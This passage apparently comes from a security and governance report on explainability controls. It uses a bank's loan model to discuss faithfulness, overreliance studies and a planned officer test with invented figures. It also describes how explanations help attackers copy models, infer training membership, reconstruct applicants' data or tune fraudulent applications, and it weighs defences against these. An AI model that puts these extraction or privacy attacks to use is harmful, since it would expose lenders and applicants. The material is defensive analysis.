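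*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a different impossibility result for much simpler models. Even one group of correlated features can make attribution to individual features fail, though attribution to groups can still work. This is another reason to list the bank's joint deduction separately.

An explanation can also be faithful and stable but give the reader almost no information. By the standard of Günther and colleagues, an explanation is informative only if the models consistent with it are less complex as a group than the full set, judged roughly by how well they could fit random labels. An explanation can rule out a few models without meeting this standard.

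The negative results extend beyond SHAP and gradients to counterfactuals, which are uninformative if all one knows is that the score changes smoothly with the input. They become informative if one also knows a limit on how fast the score can change. Suppose the applicant's score would be 0.55 with a debt of 20,000 euros, and the bank guarantees that changing the debt by 1,000 euros never changes the score by more than 0.05. The applicant then knows that any debt between 19,000 and 21,000 euros would lead to approval, all else being equal. Without the guarantee, they know only that a debt of 20,000 euros would.

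Günther and colleagues suspect that a model can have useful local explanations for every input only if the model is simple. They proved this for their own definition of "useful" and for several common explanation methods.

### Explanations from a provider with opposed interests

A developer who explains a model in order to repair it has good reason to look for the most accurate explanation, but a bank explaining a refusal to an applicant who may challenge it has other interests. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call the first situation cooperative and the second adversarial, and argue that most legal duties to explain concern adversarial situations.

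Bordt and colleagues start from the fact that the same decision usually has several defensible explanations. By changing the reference input, the bank can attribute the refused applicant's shortfall entirely to the debt or entirely to the late payment, and each attribution has an infidelity of 0 for the reference input it uses. A bank that would rather not draw attention to a doubtful credit bureau entry can name the debt and pass the test without giving a false figure. With dozens or hundreds of features, there are many more explanations to choose from, and Bordt and colleagues think that outsiders could not detect how the provider had chosen among them.

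Testing the explanations may not solve this. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the decision. An examiner with enough access to do more could test the decisions directly, for instance by changing applicants' sex and counting how many outcomes change, and would no longer need the provider's explanation. Bordt and colleagues conclude that anyone unwilling to give the provider this discretion should forbid black boxes and require readable or otherwise constrained models.

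This is a strong argument against relying on the bank's explanations to detect discrimination. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) likewise holds that post-hoc methods cannot certify that a model reasons fairly. The argument is weaker for the individual applicant. Someone who learns that a late payment counted against them can check whether it happened, and no statistical test of the bank's decisions would tell them that. Readable models also leave the provider some discretion, since a scorecard's reasons depend on the reference input. If the bank fixes its choices in advance, it should record them where an auditor can see them.

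A dishonest provider may go further than choosing among accurate explanations, because developers can deliberately build models that yield innocuous explanations. Auditors therefore shouldn't rely on explanations that the provider has selected. They need enough access to produce their own:

| Test | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Changing the named features | The model version that made the decision, its threshold, and scores for inputs of the auditor's choice |
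| Near-identical inputs and new seeds | The explanation software as well, with its reference input and settings |
| Randomised weights | The model's weights |
| Shuffled labels and planted causes | The training data and training code |

Auditors also need to draw their own sample of real decisions, with the letters the bank sent. They can rerun these applications to confirm that the model they are testing made those decisions.

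An applicant has none of this access, and one explanation of one refusal gives them little to test. A supervisory authority or a court can ask for more, but a bank that rents its model may be unable to provide it. The bank should therefore write the auditor's access into its contract with the vendor before it uses the model on applicants.

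## Testing whether explanations help the people who use them

An explanation can match the model closely without helping the loan officer who reads it. Experiments with people are therefore needed to test OWASP's claims that explanations can raise trust and sometimes prevent overreliance.

### Why trust is the wrong target

Trust is an attitude, usually measured with a questionnaire, while reliance is what people do with the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and argue that trust scores don't show whether people rely on a model appropriately. An officer may trust a model because it usually agrees with them, or distrust it but follow it anyway because they lack time. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier experiment in which people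 performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

Two error rates show whether officers follow the model only when it is right:

overreliance = wrong recommendations accepted / all wrong recommendations

underreliance = right recommendations rejected / all right recommendations

The bank needs to measure both overreliance and underreliance, because an officer who rejected every recommendation would have an overreliance of zero. OWASP's #EXPLAINABILITY entry mentions only overreliance, but its #AI PROGRAM entry, on governing AI across an organisation, lists both as risks.

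A third measure is the accuracy of the officer and the model together. If a is the share of recommendations that are right, U is underreliance and O is overreliance, then for a choice between approving and refusing

joint accuracy = a·(1 − U) + (1 − a)·(1 − O)

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and an officer accepts 80% of its correct recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones. Their joint accuracy is 74%. If an explanation raises both acceptance rates by 10 percentage points, joint accuracy rises to 80%. The officer is no better at spotting mistakes, and would have reached the same accuracy by accepting every recommendation without reading it.

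Tests of explanations have to compare the joint accuracy of the person and the model with what each achieves alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that earlier studies reporting better decisions with explanations had mostly used models far more accurate than the participants. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the model 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%. The explanations brought people's accuracy closer to the model's, but the model was more accurate on its own.

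### Explanations that raised acceptance of all advice

Bansal and colleagues then ran an experiment in which people and models were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, with help from a model that was right 84% of the time. Others answered logic questions from the American law school admission test with help from a model that was right 65% of the time. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

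One group saw the model's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or phrases for the reviews or a short written argument for the law school questions. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. People who saw the answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, better than people or the model alone, and those who also saw highlighted words supporting the model's answer were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations made no significant difference to the joint accuracy of people and the model on any of the three tasks. For reviews, explanations written by a person were not significantly better than automatic ones.

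Those averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the model's answer tended to improve people's accuracy when the model was right and reduce it when the model was wrong. On book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the model's mistakes on book reviews, so participants may have learned to be careful.

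One study also tested more cautious explanations, which included the case for the second most likely answer when the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with uncertain recommendations less often. This helps only if they can work out the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Explanations that made mistakes easy to see

The Stanford article that OWASP cites describes work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who suspected that explanations had failed in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. To test this, they ran five studies with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, roughly as often as people were in pilot tests.

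The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. Overreliance was about the same with and without the path on mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares. The path reduced overreliance on mazes of 50 by 50 squares, because checking whether a line crosses a wall takes much less effort than searching a large maze.

How the explanation was presented also mattered. When written directions ("left, up, right") replaced the highlighted path, overreliance was higher than with the path and no lower than with the suggestion alone. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw that version, so overreliance can get very low but might not stay at zero in a larger group.

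Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when each correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. In the last study, people placed a higher financial value on explanations when the maze was hard or the explanation was easy to follow.

These results support OWASP's "in some cases", but the maze is an unusually favourable case. Checking whether the path crosses a wall proves whether the exit is right, while no explanation of a credit score can prove that an applicant will repay. The closest equivalent at the bank is checking for an error in the file. If the explanation mentions a late payment in June and the applicant's bank statement is next to it on the screen, the officer can check the entry in seconds. If the model has learned a bad rule from old loans, the officer has no comparable way to spot the mistake.

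The simulated AI was also unusual because its wrong answers always came with visibly wrong explanations. A post-hoc explanation of a real model's decision may look reasonable even when the decision is wrong.

### Clinicians and biased models

We might expect professionals to notice bad explanations more often than crowd workers do. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They first assessed two patients without help, then three with an ordinary model and three with a deliberately biased one.

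In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's account of the study, Malcom and Smith report that one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on. Without any AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the models raised or lowered that figure.

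| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased models, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not have restored all the lost accuracy.

Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, that the explanations were meant to be obviously wrong, with the model relying only on areas unrelated to the illness. One of them highlighted signs of low bone density, which indicate a patient's age but not pneumonia. The heatmap showed only the highlighted bone, so clinicians had to work out for themselves what the model inferred from it and why that inference was bad. The study was an online survey, and clinicians who treat patients may read heatmaps less well than specialists.

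A smaller study suggests that specialists may gain little from heatmaps as well. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In the study it rated most rigorous, 118 participants preferred counterfactual explanations of images to LIME and relevance propagation, and reported more trust and better understanding. But the participants were not experts, and their ratings do not show whether the counterfactual explanations would have improved their decisions.

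### Fluent explanations from language models

A language model usually adds supporting details to its answer without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how these details affect people. They gave 308 participants difficult yes-or-no questions with prepared answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers included an explanation, some links to sources, and some both.

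| Answer came with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When participants saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, and more confident in both. They also reduced the share who were likely to ask a follow-up question about a right answer from 71.4% to 28.2%. Discouraging further questions is a problem when the answer is wrong.

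Sources made participants more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, as a control against overreliance should. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Some said they took missing links as a warning, so the presence of sources may influence people who never read them. The sources in this study were real and mostly accurate, but poor or invented ones could have misled people who didn't check them.

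The best choice also depends on how often the model is right. When half of the answers were wrong, participants reached 52.6% accuracy with sources alone and 47.7% with explanations alone. If 80% of the answers had been right, and participants had accepted right and wrong answers as often as they did in the study, accuracy would have been slightly higher with explanations (66.0%) than with sources (65.1%). This is because participants accepted more answers, both right and wrong, when they saw explanations. Accepting every answer would have given 80% accuracy.

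Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. This fits OWASP's description of a user who notices an error in the reasoning. A model that writes more consistent text could therefore remove one of the few warnings readers notice, without giving better answers.

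In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants each checked eight claims with the help of a language model and could open two evidence documents in the same window. They had to decide whether to use the model's verdict or do more research. Most named the evidence as their most useful source of information, whether the model was right or wrong. When they also had a written explanation, they used the evidence less often, but went back to it when the explanation seemed weak.

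Participants who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the evidence. This correlation doesn't show that trust made people check less. But it should worry a bank that wants explanations to raise its officers' trust, because the officers who trust the model most may be the least likely to open the file.

### Effort, expertise and stakes

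Vasconcelos and colleagues explain overreliance as a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from it, usually without thinking about it explicitly. In a simplified form, checking is worthwhile for an officer if

chance the model is wrong × chance that checking reveals it × cost of a mistake to the officer > effort of checking

Suppose the model is wrong in 20% of cases, a check finds half of the mistakes, and the officer would spend ten minutes to avoid one mistake. A check is then worth up to one minute of the officer's time. If the model is wrong in only 5% of cases, a check is worth up to 15 seconds. Officers therefore have less reason to check a more accurate model, and they may let a larger share of its mistakes through.

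This account explains much of the evidence. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that reading a written argument for an answer to a reading comprehension question takes about as much effort as answering the question, so the argument saves little work. A heatmap takes only a moment to look at, but it rarely helps people who can't interpret it find the mistake. People can spot a contradiction between two sentences with almost no effort.

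But effort alone can't explain why explanations made people accept more wrong advice. If participants had ignored the explanations, they would have accepted wrong answers as often as they did without them. Kim and colleagues mention that people may take fluent text, or the mere presence of an explanation, as a sign that the system is competent. In their maze task, Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately removed features known to affect trust. An explanation on a bank's screen is likely to make some mistakes easier to find and also make every recommendation more persuasive. Which effect is larger probably varies from one screen to another.

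A reader has to understand both the task and the explanation. The clinicians knew about pneumonia but not necessarily about heatmaps. A loan officer would recognise a debt that a customer has already repaid, but may not know what to do with an attribution of −0.25. Most experiments provide little evidence about such people. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies used novices.

The stakes in experiments also differ from those at work. A loan officer who approves a bad loan risks more than the 50-cent bonus a participant might lose, which should encourage checking. But if the bank rewards officers for the number of files they close, an officer may lose nothing by wrongly refusing a loan, however much the refusal harms the applicant.

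Raees and Papangelis counted seven positive effects on appropriate reliance, five negative effects and six cases with no clear effect across the interventions they reviewed, some of which were not explanations. A bank can't infer from these results that its own explanation will help, so it has to test the explanation with its own officers.

### A test the bank can run

The bank should include recommendations it knows to be wrong in the test, so that it can see whether users accept bad advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports better decisions with explanations, but the study could not have detected such overreliance because it included only cases in which the advice was correct. The bank should use closed or invented files for the test so that no real applicant is affected.

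Repayment is a poor standard for judging which recommendations are wrong, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It is easier to use files for which the lending policy gives a clear answer. For example, an applicant with a stable income and high debt should score 0.60 and get the loan. The bank adds a false late payment to the record, which lowers the score to 0.30, and includes a statement in the file showing that the payment arrived on time. In other files it removes a real late payment, so the model wrongly recommends approval. The test needs both kinds of error because an officer could otherwise do well by approving everyone.

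Some of the planted errors should be ones that the explanation cannot reveal. Suppose the bank's policy is to accept applicants who have a guarantor, but the model has no feature for guarantors. An accurate explanation of the refusal will list the debt and the late payment and look convincing. The officer has to read the rest of the file to find the mistake.

The bank then assigns officers to groups at random. One group sees the recommendation, the score and the threshold, and a second group also sees the explanation. The first group needs the score because Bansal and colleagues found that showing people the model's confidence alone helped them as much as explanations did. A third group works without the model to show how well officers decide alone.

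The bank could show a fourth group of officers real recommendations with shuffled explanations, to test whether officers respond to an explanation's content or only to its presence. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes this method. The researchers kept the model's recommended insulin dose but shuffled the reasons given for it, without telling the clinicians.

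Officers should use their normal screen and work at their normal pace. In most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people made their own decision before they saw the model's advice and could then revise it. This shows whose mind the advice changed, but deciding first also makes people think harder. A bank whose officers normally see the recommendation straight away would therefore get an overly favourable result if it tested them this way.

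Before the test, the bank writes down when it will keep the explanation. It could require all of the following, compared with the group that sees no explanation:

- officers accept at least 10 percentage points fewer wrong recommendations, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction excludes zero;
- they reject at most 3 points more right recommendations;
- joint accuracy is higher at the error rate the bank expects in live use, and higher than that of the officers or the model alone.

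The figures below are invented. Each group has 40 officers, and each officer handles 30 files. Six of the 30 files have a wrong recommendation. Three of those six contain a false or missing entry, and the other three involve a fact that the model does not use.

| Result (invented figures) | No explanation | Explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted, error in an entry | 72 of 120 (60%) | 30 of 120 (25%) | 76 of 120 (63%) |
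| Wrong advice accepted, fact not used by the model | 72 of 120 (60%) | 66 of 120 (55%) | 78 of 120 (65%) |
| All wrong advice accepted | 144 of 240 (60%) | 96 of 240 (40%) | 154 of 240 (64%) |
| Right advice rejected | 96 of 960 (10%) | 115 of 960 (12%) | 86 of 960 (9%) |
| Joint accuracy | 80.0% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 5.3 |

Officers without the model were right 76% of the time, and the model alone was right 80%. With the real explanation, overreliance fell by 20 points. If all 240 decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 11 to 29 points. But each officer made six decisions, which tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is a moderate 0.2, the interval widens to about 8 to 32 points, which still excludes zero. The share of correct recommendations that officers rejected rose by 2 points, which is within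 the limit.

Most of the improvement came from catching errors in the entries. The explanation hardly helped officers with facts that the model doesn't use, so the bank still needs another way to catch those facts. Officers trusted the system most when they saw shuffled explanations, but these didn't improve accuracy. A bank that had only asked officers about their trust would have chosen the shuffled explanations.

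The third condition depends on how often the model is wrong in live use. If it is wrong in 20% of cases, as in the test, the explanation passes. If it is wrong in only 5%, and officers accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones at the same rates as in the test, joint accuracy is 87.5% without the explanation and 86.6% with it. The explanation helps officers catch more of the model's mistakes, but they also overrule more of its correct recommendations, which are far more common. In this example, the explanation improves accuracy only if the model is wrong in more than about 9% of cases. At a 5% error rate, the model alone would be 95% accurate, so the bank would also have to ask which cases its officers should review. It may also give wrongful refusals and bad loans different weights if it considers one worse than the other.

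Officers will probably be more alert during a test than during normal work, particularly if they notice that one file in five contains a mistake. Overreliance may therefore be higher in live use than in the test. The bank can get a better estimate by occasionally adding a planted file to normal work, with the officers' general agreement and a safeguard that stops any loan on that file from being paid out.

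If the explanation fails the test, the bank can remove it from the officers' screen or change it and test again. A sensible first change would be to put the bank statement beside the entry it confirms or contradicts, so that officers can check the entry more easily. Refused applicants are still owed an explanation whatever the officers' results, and the refusal letter needs its own test. The bank could give volunteers an invented financial history and a refusal letter with one false entry, then count how many find the entry and know how to dispute it.

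## What explanations give away to attackers

Explaining why a bank refused a loan reveals something about the bank's model to every applicant, including those with bad intentions. OWASP covers this kind of risk under #DISCRETE, a control for minimising access to technical details that could help attackers select and tailor their attacks. Organisations should treat such details as an asset in their information security management by classifying them, training staff to protect them and including them in risk analysis. OWASP's examples include considering the risk before publishing technical articles, favouring types of model that attackers know less well, and minimising technical details in model output.

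OWASP tells organisations to weigh #DISCRETE against #AI TRANSPARENCY. The entry doesn't mention #EXPLAINABILITY, although an explanation is a technical detail in the model's output. If anything, explanations conflict with #DISCRETE more than general notices do. The bank writes its general notice once, and a security assessor can review it before publication. But the bank produces a new explanation for every application, and the applicant decides what the application contains. Someone who collects enough explanations can combine them to copy the model, learn about people in the bank's data, or work out how to get a bad application approved.

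### Copying the model

Suppose a bank scores applicants with a linear formula that has 20 features:

score = b + w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + w₂₀·x₂₀

An attacker who can submit invented applications and read the scores must find 21 numbers: the 20 weights and the constant b. Each score gives one equation, so 21 suitable applications are enough. If the bank also returns the exact slopes, one application is enough, because the slopes of a linear formula are its weights and b follows from the score. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a simple network that recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels. Recovering it takes 784 queries when only the outputs are available and one when the slopes are too.

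Shapley values can reveal the weights in a linear formula. Each feature's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value, so anyone who knows both values can calculate the weight, unless the two are equal.

The bank's own loan model isn't linear, because of the joint deduction for debt and late payment. For the refused applicant, the slopes are +0.10 for income and −0.30 each for the debt and the late payment. Together with the score of 0.30, they produce the same formula that LIME fitted to the nearest copies of the application:

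0.80 + 0.10·I − 0.30·D − 0.30·L

This formula, used as a copy of the model, gets all eight decisions right at the threshold of 0.50, although two of its scores are wrong. A copy based on the applicant's Shapley values, with (0,0,0) as the baseline, gets six right and wrongly refuses people who have no stable income and only one of the two problems.

Larger models are harder to copy, but slopes still help attackers copy them. In experiments by Milli and colleagues, using slopes reduced the number of queries needed to copy a model about a hundredfold for a small image network and about tenfold for two larger ones. Replacing exact slopes with SmoothGrad's averages made practically no difference, so a bank can't assume that processing the slopes will hide the model.

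Counterfactuals help attackers by showing where the model's decision changes. In *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) report that offering several different counterfactuals per query makes the model easier to copy. Unfortunately, refused applicants also benefit from having several.

A competitor could use a copy of the model to avoid the cost of developing its own. An attacker could use a copy to test false applications without the bank noticing. Withholding explanations slows copying but doesn't prevent it, since an attacker who can read the scores can use LIME to generate their own explanations.

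### Learning about people in the data

Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. The bank trains its model on past borrowers, so someone who works out that a neighbour's record was included learns that the neighbour once had a loan there. If a model were trained only on patients with a certain disease, membership would reveal a diagnosis.

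*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) was the first extensive study of how explanations help attackers find out whether a record was in a model's training data. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records. Attributions usually vary more across features near that boundary, so a more even attribution suggests that the record was in the training data. Plain gradients leaked more than integrated gradients and relevance propagation. SmoothGrad was more resistant, but Shokri and colleagues think this is because it relies on unrealistic inputs, which can also make explanations less faithful.

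Explanations that show the training records that most influenced a decision give away far more. Shokri and colleagues tested one such method and, for data with many features, could reconstruct almost the entire training set. Unusual records tend to have the most influence, so members of minorities were at particular risk.

With few features, however, attributions in their artificial data revealed nothing about membership. The bank's loan model allows only eight different applications, and many past borrowers share each one, so its explanations can hardly single anybody out. The small number of features provides this protection, which a readable model doesn't automatically have. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025), a review of 57 articles, describes a study by Naretto and colleagues in which membership inference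 worked better on decision trees, and on readable copies of black boxes, than on the black boxes themselves.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tried to identify people in a model's training data by using the distance between each person's record and its counterfactual. With one method of generating counterfactuals for home equity credit data, they identified 5.13% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The reliability of a flag depends on how many of the people tested were in the training data. If half were, about 84% of those flagged would really have been in it. If only one in a hundred were, the figure would be about 5%. In several other settings, the attack did little better than guessing.

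It is also easy to blame explanations for leaks that would have occurred without them. The relevant figure is

leak due to the explanation = success with the explanation − success of the same attack without it

Few studies isolate the difference that explanations make to an attack. Liu and colleagues used attributions to decide which parts of an image to alter, then measured how the model's confidence fell. They identified 2.2% to 3.7% of training images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other images. But Oksuz and colleagues point out that a version of the attack without explanations also did much better than older attacks.

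*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods on three sets of images and found up to 74.9% more leakage than Liu and colleagues had reported. The attack used only the explanation, not the model's label or confidence. The results show that earlier tests underestimated the risk for image models, but they are weak evidence about a credit model with a few dozen features.

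An explanation can also reveal the record it explains, whether or not that record was in the training data. In the loan model, a feature's Shapley value against (0,0,0) is zero if the applicant lacks the feature and nonzero if they have it. Someone who found a printout with the values +0.10, −0.25 and −0.25 would therefore know that the refused applicant had all three features. Toma and Kikuchi showed that exact Shapley values for a linear regression always allow the input to be reconstructed exactly. Luo and colleagues reconstructed people's data from the explanations of commercial services, though less precisely. Duddu and Boutet inferred race or sex from the explanations of models that used neither, because other features were correlated with them. The bank should protect stored attributions as carefully as the applications themselves.

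How much of this applies to the bank depends on what access the researchers gave themselves. The examples below come from Milli and colleagues and from the review by Oksuz and colleagues.

| Explanation | Result | Access assumed | Realistic for the bank? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw slopes | Copy of a digit recogniser reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries instead of 1,000 | Slopes for any input | Only if its software returns slopes to outsiders |
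| Gradient explanations | Copy of an image model reached 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries instead of 20 million | Millions of automated queries | No |
| Counterfactuals | Copy of an income model agreed with it in about 93% of cases after 1,000 queries | A counterfactual for every query | For an open online loan checker, yes; for formal applications, hardly |
| Counterfactuals | Exact copies of decision trees and forests | An optimal counterfactual each time | Only if its search is that precise |
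| Counterfactual distance | 5.13% of training records identified, with 1% false alarms | Each person's full record and a query about it | Only by applying in other people's names, or through an open checker |
| Self-influence (a record's effect on its own prediction) | Training records identified | The model and its training process | No, except for insiders |
| Exact Shapley values | Exact reconstruction of a person's data from a linear model | That person's explanation | Yes, if explanations are stolen or shared |

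Formal applications are slow and tied to a person's identity, which rules out most attacks that need many queries. An anonymous online tool that gives reasons for its estimate would remove this protection. Oksuz and colleagues say there are few mature studies of explanations from language models, so the bank has little evidence about what its expense agent might reveal.

### Learning how to get past the model

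Allana and colleagues note that counterfactuals can help an adversary find the change that would alter a model's decision. The refused applicant knows from the bank's letter that a higher income wouldn't have helped, and that removing either the debt or the late payment would have. The letter also gives the limit of 20,000 euros, so a dishonest applicant who owes 24,000 knows that hiding 4,000 is enough.

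Both reviews exclude this kind of attack, so there is less measured evidence about it than about copying or membership inference. But the attack requires no sophisticated method. An honest applicant would use the same sentence to repay 4,000 euros or dispute a false entry, and no wording of the letter could help the honest applicant without also helping the dishonest one.

The bank can instead make it harder for applicants to fake changes. It can get records of debts and late payments from a credit bureau as well as from the applicant, and check large changes between two applications by the same person. This doesn't make the explanation less faithful. It also helps to ask what the explanation reveals that people don't already know. When the expense agent rejects a dinner for exceeding 60 euros, it reveals a limit that every employee can read in the travel policy.

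The balance is different for a spam or malware filter, where the sender of a blocked file is often the attacker. The operator can reasonably give the sender no reasons while giving a full explanation to the analyst who reviews the block.

### What each defence costs

The simplest defence is to give fewer or coarser reasons. Leaving the limit of 20,000 euros out of the letter would force a dishonest applicant to guess how much debt to hide, but it would also keep an honest one from knowing how much to repay. Offering only one counterfactual reveals less about the model, but it may leave out the entry that is wrong.

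Ben Hmida and colleagues tested milder forms of this on attributions by capping extreme values, masking some of them and adding calibrated noise. These measures reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95% and made the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. That is a good trade-off for the image models they tested, but a single explanation can lose much more than the average. If the bank capped the refused applicant's Shapley values at 0.20, they would be +0.10, −0.20 and −0.20. These add up to −0.30, but the real difference from the reference score is −0.40, so an officer could no longer check the sum.

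The bank can also give its reasons in words and withhold raw values such as slopes, weights and exact scores, which are the most useful information for copying the model. The reasons can still be true, but the applicant can't check how much each one counted, so someone with fuller access has to check for them.

Query limits don't make explanations less faithful. They cause the bank few problems with formal applications, but they would hinder an auditor who needs thousands of altered applications to test an explanation. They also become less effective as each explanation reveals more. Oksuz and colleagues warn that copying a model with counterfactuals may take so few queries that it looks like normal use, and that an attacker can spread the queries over several identities. Monitoring for suspicious queries, covered in the next section, has the same weakness.

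Noise can come with a formal guarantee called differential privacy. In its basic form, a training procedure A has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible results,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S]

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn from the result about whether a particular person's record was included. Including the record can make a result at most about 11% more likely at ε = 0.1, and at most about 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1. Lower values of ε require more noise.

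If the bank trains its model this way, the guarantee extends to every explanation it calculates from the model alone. These explanations can still be perfectly faithful, because they describe the noisy model that makes the decisions. However, the model may decide less accurately. Liu and colleagues found that practical settings could substantially damage both the classification and the quality of the explanations. The loss can be smaller for some readable models. Allana and colleagues report good accuracy for an explainable boosting machine with differential privacy, and its developers could correct errors that the noise had introduced.

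The guarantee doesn't cover past applicants whose data the bank uses as a reference input for explanations, unless the bank protects that data separately. It also doesn't protect a new applicant's data from someone who obtains the applicant's explanation, or prevent anyone from copying the model.

Adding noise to an explanation makes it less faithful but doesn't affect the model's accuracy. With all applicants as the baseline, the refused applicant's Shapley values are −0.25 for the late payment and −0.13 for the debt. If the bank added independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to each value, the debt would appear as the main reason in about one explanation in five. An attacker who could request the same explanation 100 times with fresh noise could average the results and reduce the standard error to 0.01. To prevent this, the bank would have to store the first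 noisy explanation and return it for every repeat request.

Such noise may not stop the attack. In one study, altering the explanations changed the accuracy of copied image models by at most 0.65 percentage points. In another, Liu and colleagues added noise to a model's confidence scores, but their membership attack remained largely effective because the attributions were still exact. The bank therefore has to test all the information it releases in combination.

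A last option is to give fuller explanations only to authenticated reviewers. The explanations stay exact, but their safety then depends on the security of the reviewers' accounts and the bank's file storage. Allana and colleagues recommend giving each role only the details it needs. In their loan example, a developer investigating an error works with an invented application that resembles the real one. The invented application doesn't help if the error occurs only in the real file, so the bank also needs a procedure for granting access to individual files and recording who used that access. Encryption and a fixed retention period would limit the damage from a stolen account.

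### Who should receive which details

The bank would probably do best to give applicants short, exact reasons and reserve complete explanations for a few authenticated people. The table applies this to the loan model.

| Recipient | What the bank releases | What it withholds | Legal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public and users of an online loan checker | General notice; at most a rough estimate | Reasons tied to the input, and scores | General information about automated decisions when the bank collects personal data |
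| Refused applicant, once identified | Deciding facts as recorded, the debt limit, single changes that would have been enough, how to object | Weights, slopes, exact score | Intelligible account of how the bank used their data (EU); specific principal reasons (US) |
| Loan officer | The same, plus the score, threshold and attributions for assigned files | Slopes, training records, bulk downloads | None for the officer's screen |
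| Developer | Full calculation, on invented files where possible | Real files, unless an error requires one | None |
| Security assessor | A separate test copy of the model, with as many queries as needed | Real applicants' identities | None |
| Auditor | Complete record of sampled decisions, and access for independent tests | Identities that the audit doesn't require | Depends on the type of audit |
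| Supervisory authority or court | Everything needed to examine the decision | Nothing relevant to the case | Full account, if the bank wants to keep part of it from the applicant as a trade secret |

The bank has the least flexibility in the applicant's row. A reader can work out five of the eight possible decisions from the letter to the refused applicant. The letter gives the results for both problems together and for each one alone, adds that income made no difference, and implies that the bank would approve someone with a stable income and neither problem. For a model with thirty features, a similar letter would reveal only a tiny share of the possible decisions.

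An American bank could leave the debt limit out of its letter, because it doesn't have to say how a factor counted. A European bank would take a greater risk by doing so, since the applicant could no longer tell how a different amount of debt would have changed the result. Neither bank may add noise that changes the reasons. A bank that can't accept how much an accurate letter reveals has to verify applications more strictly or change the model.

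## Running explanations alongside the other OWASP controls

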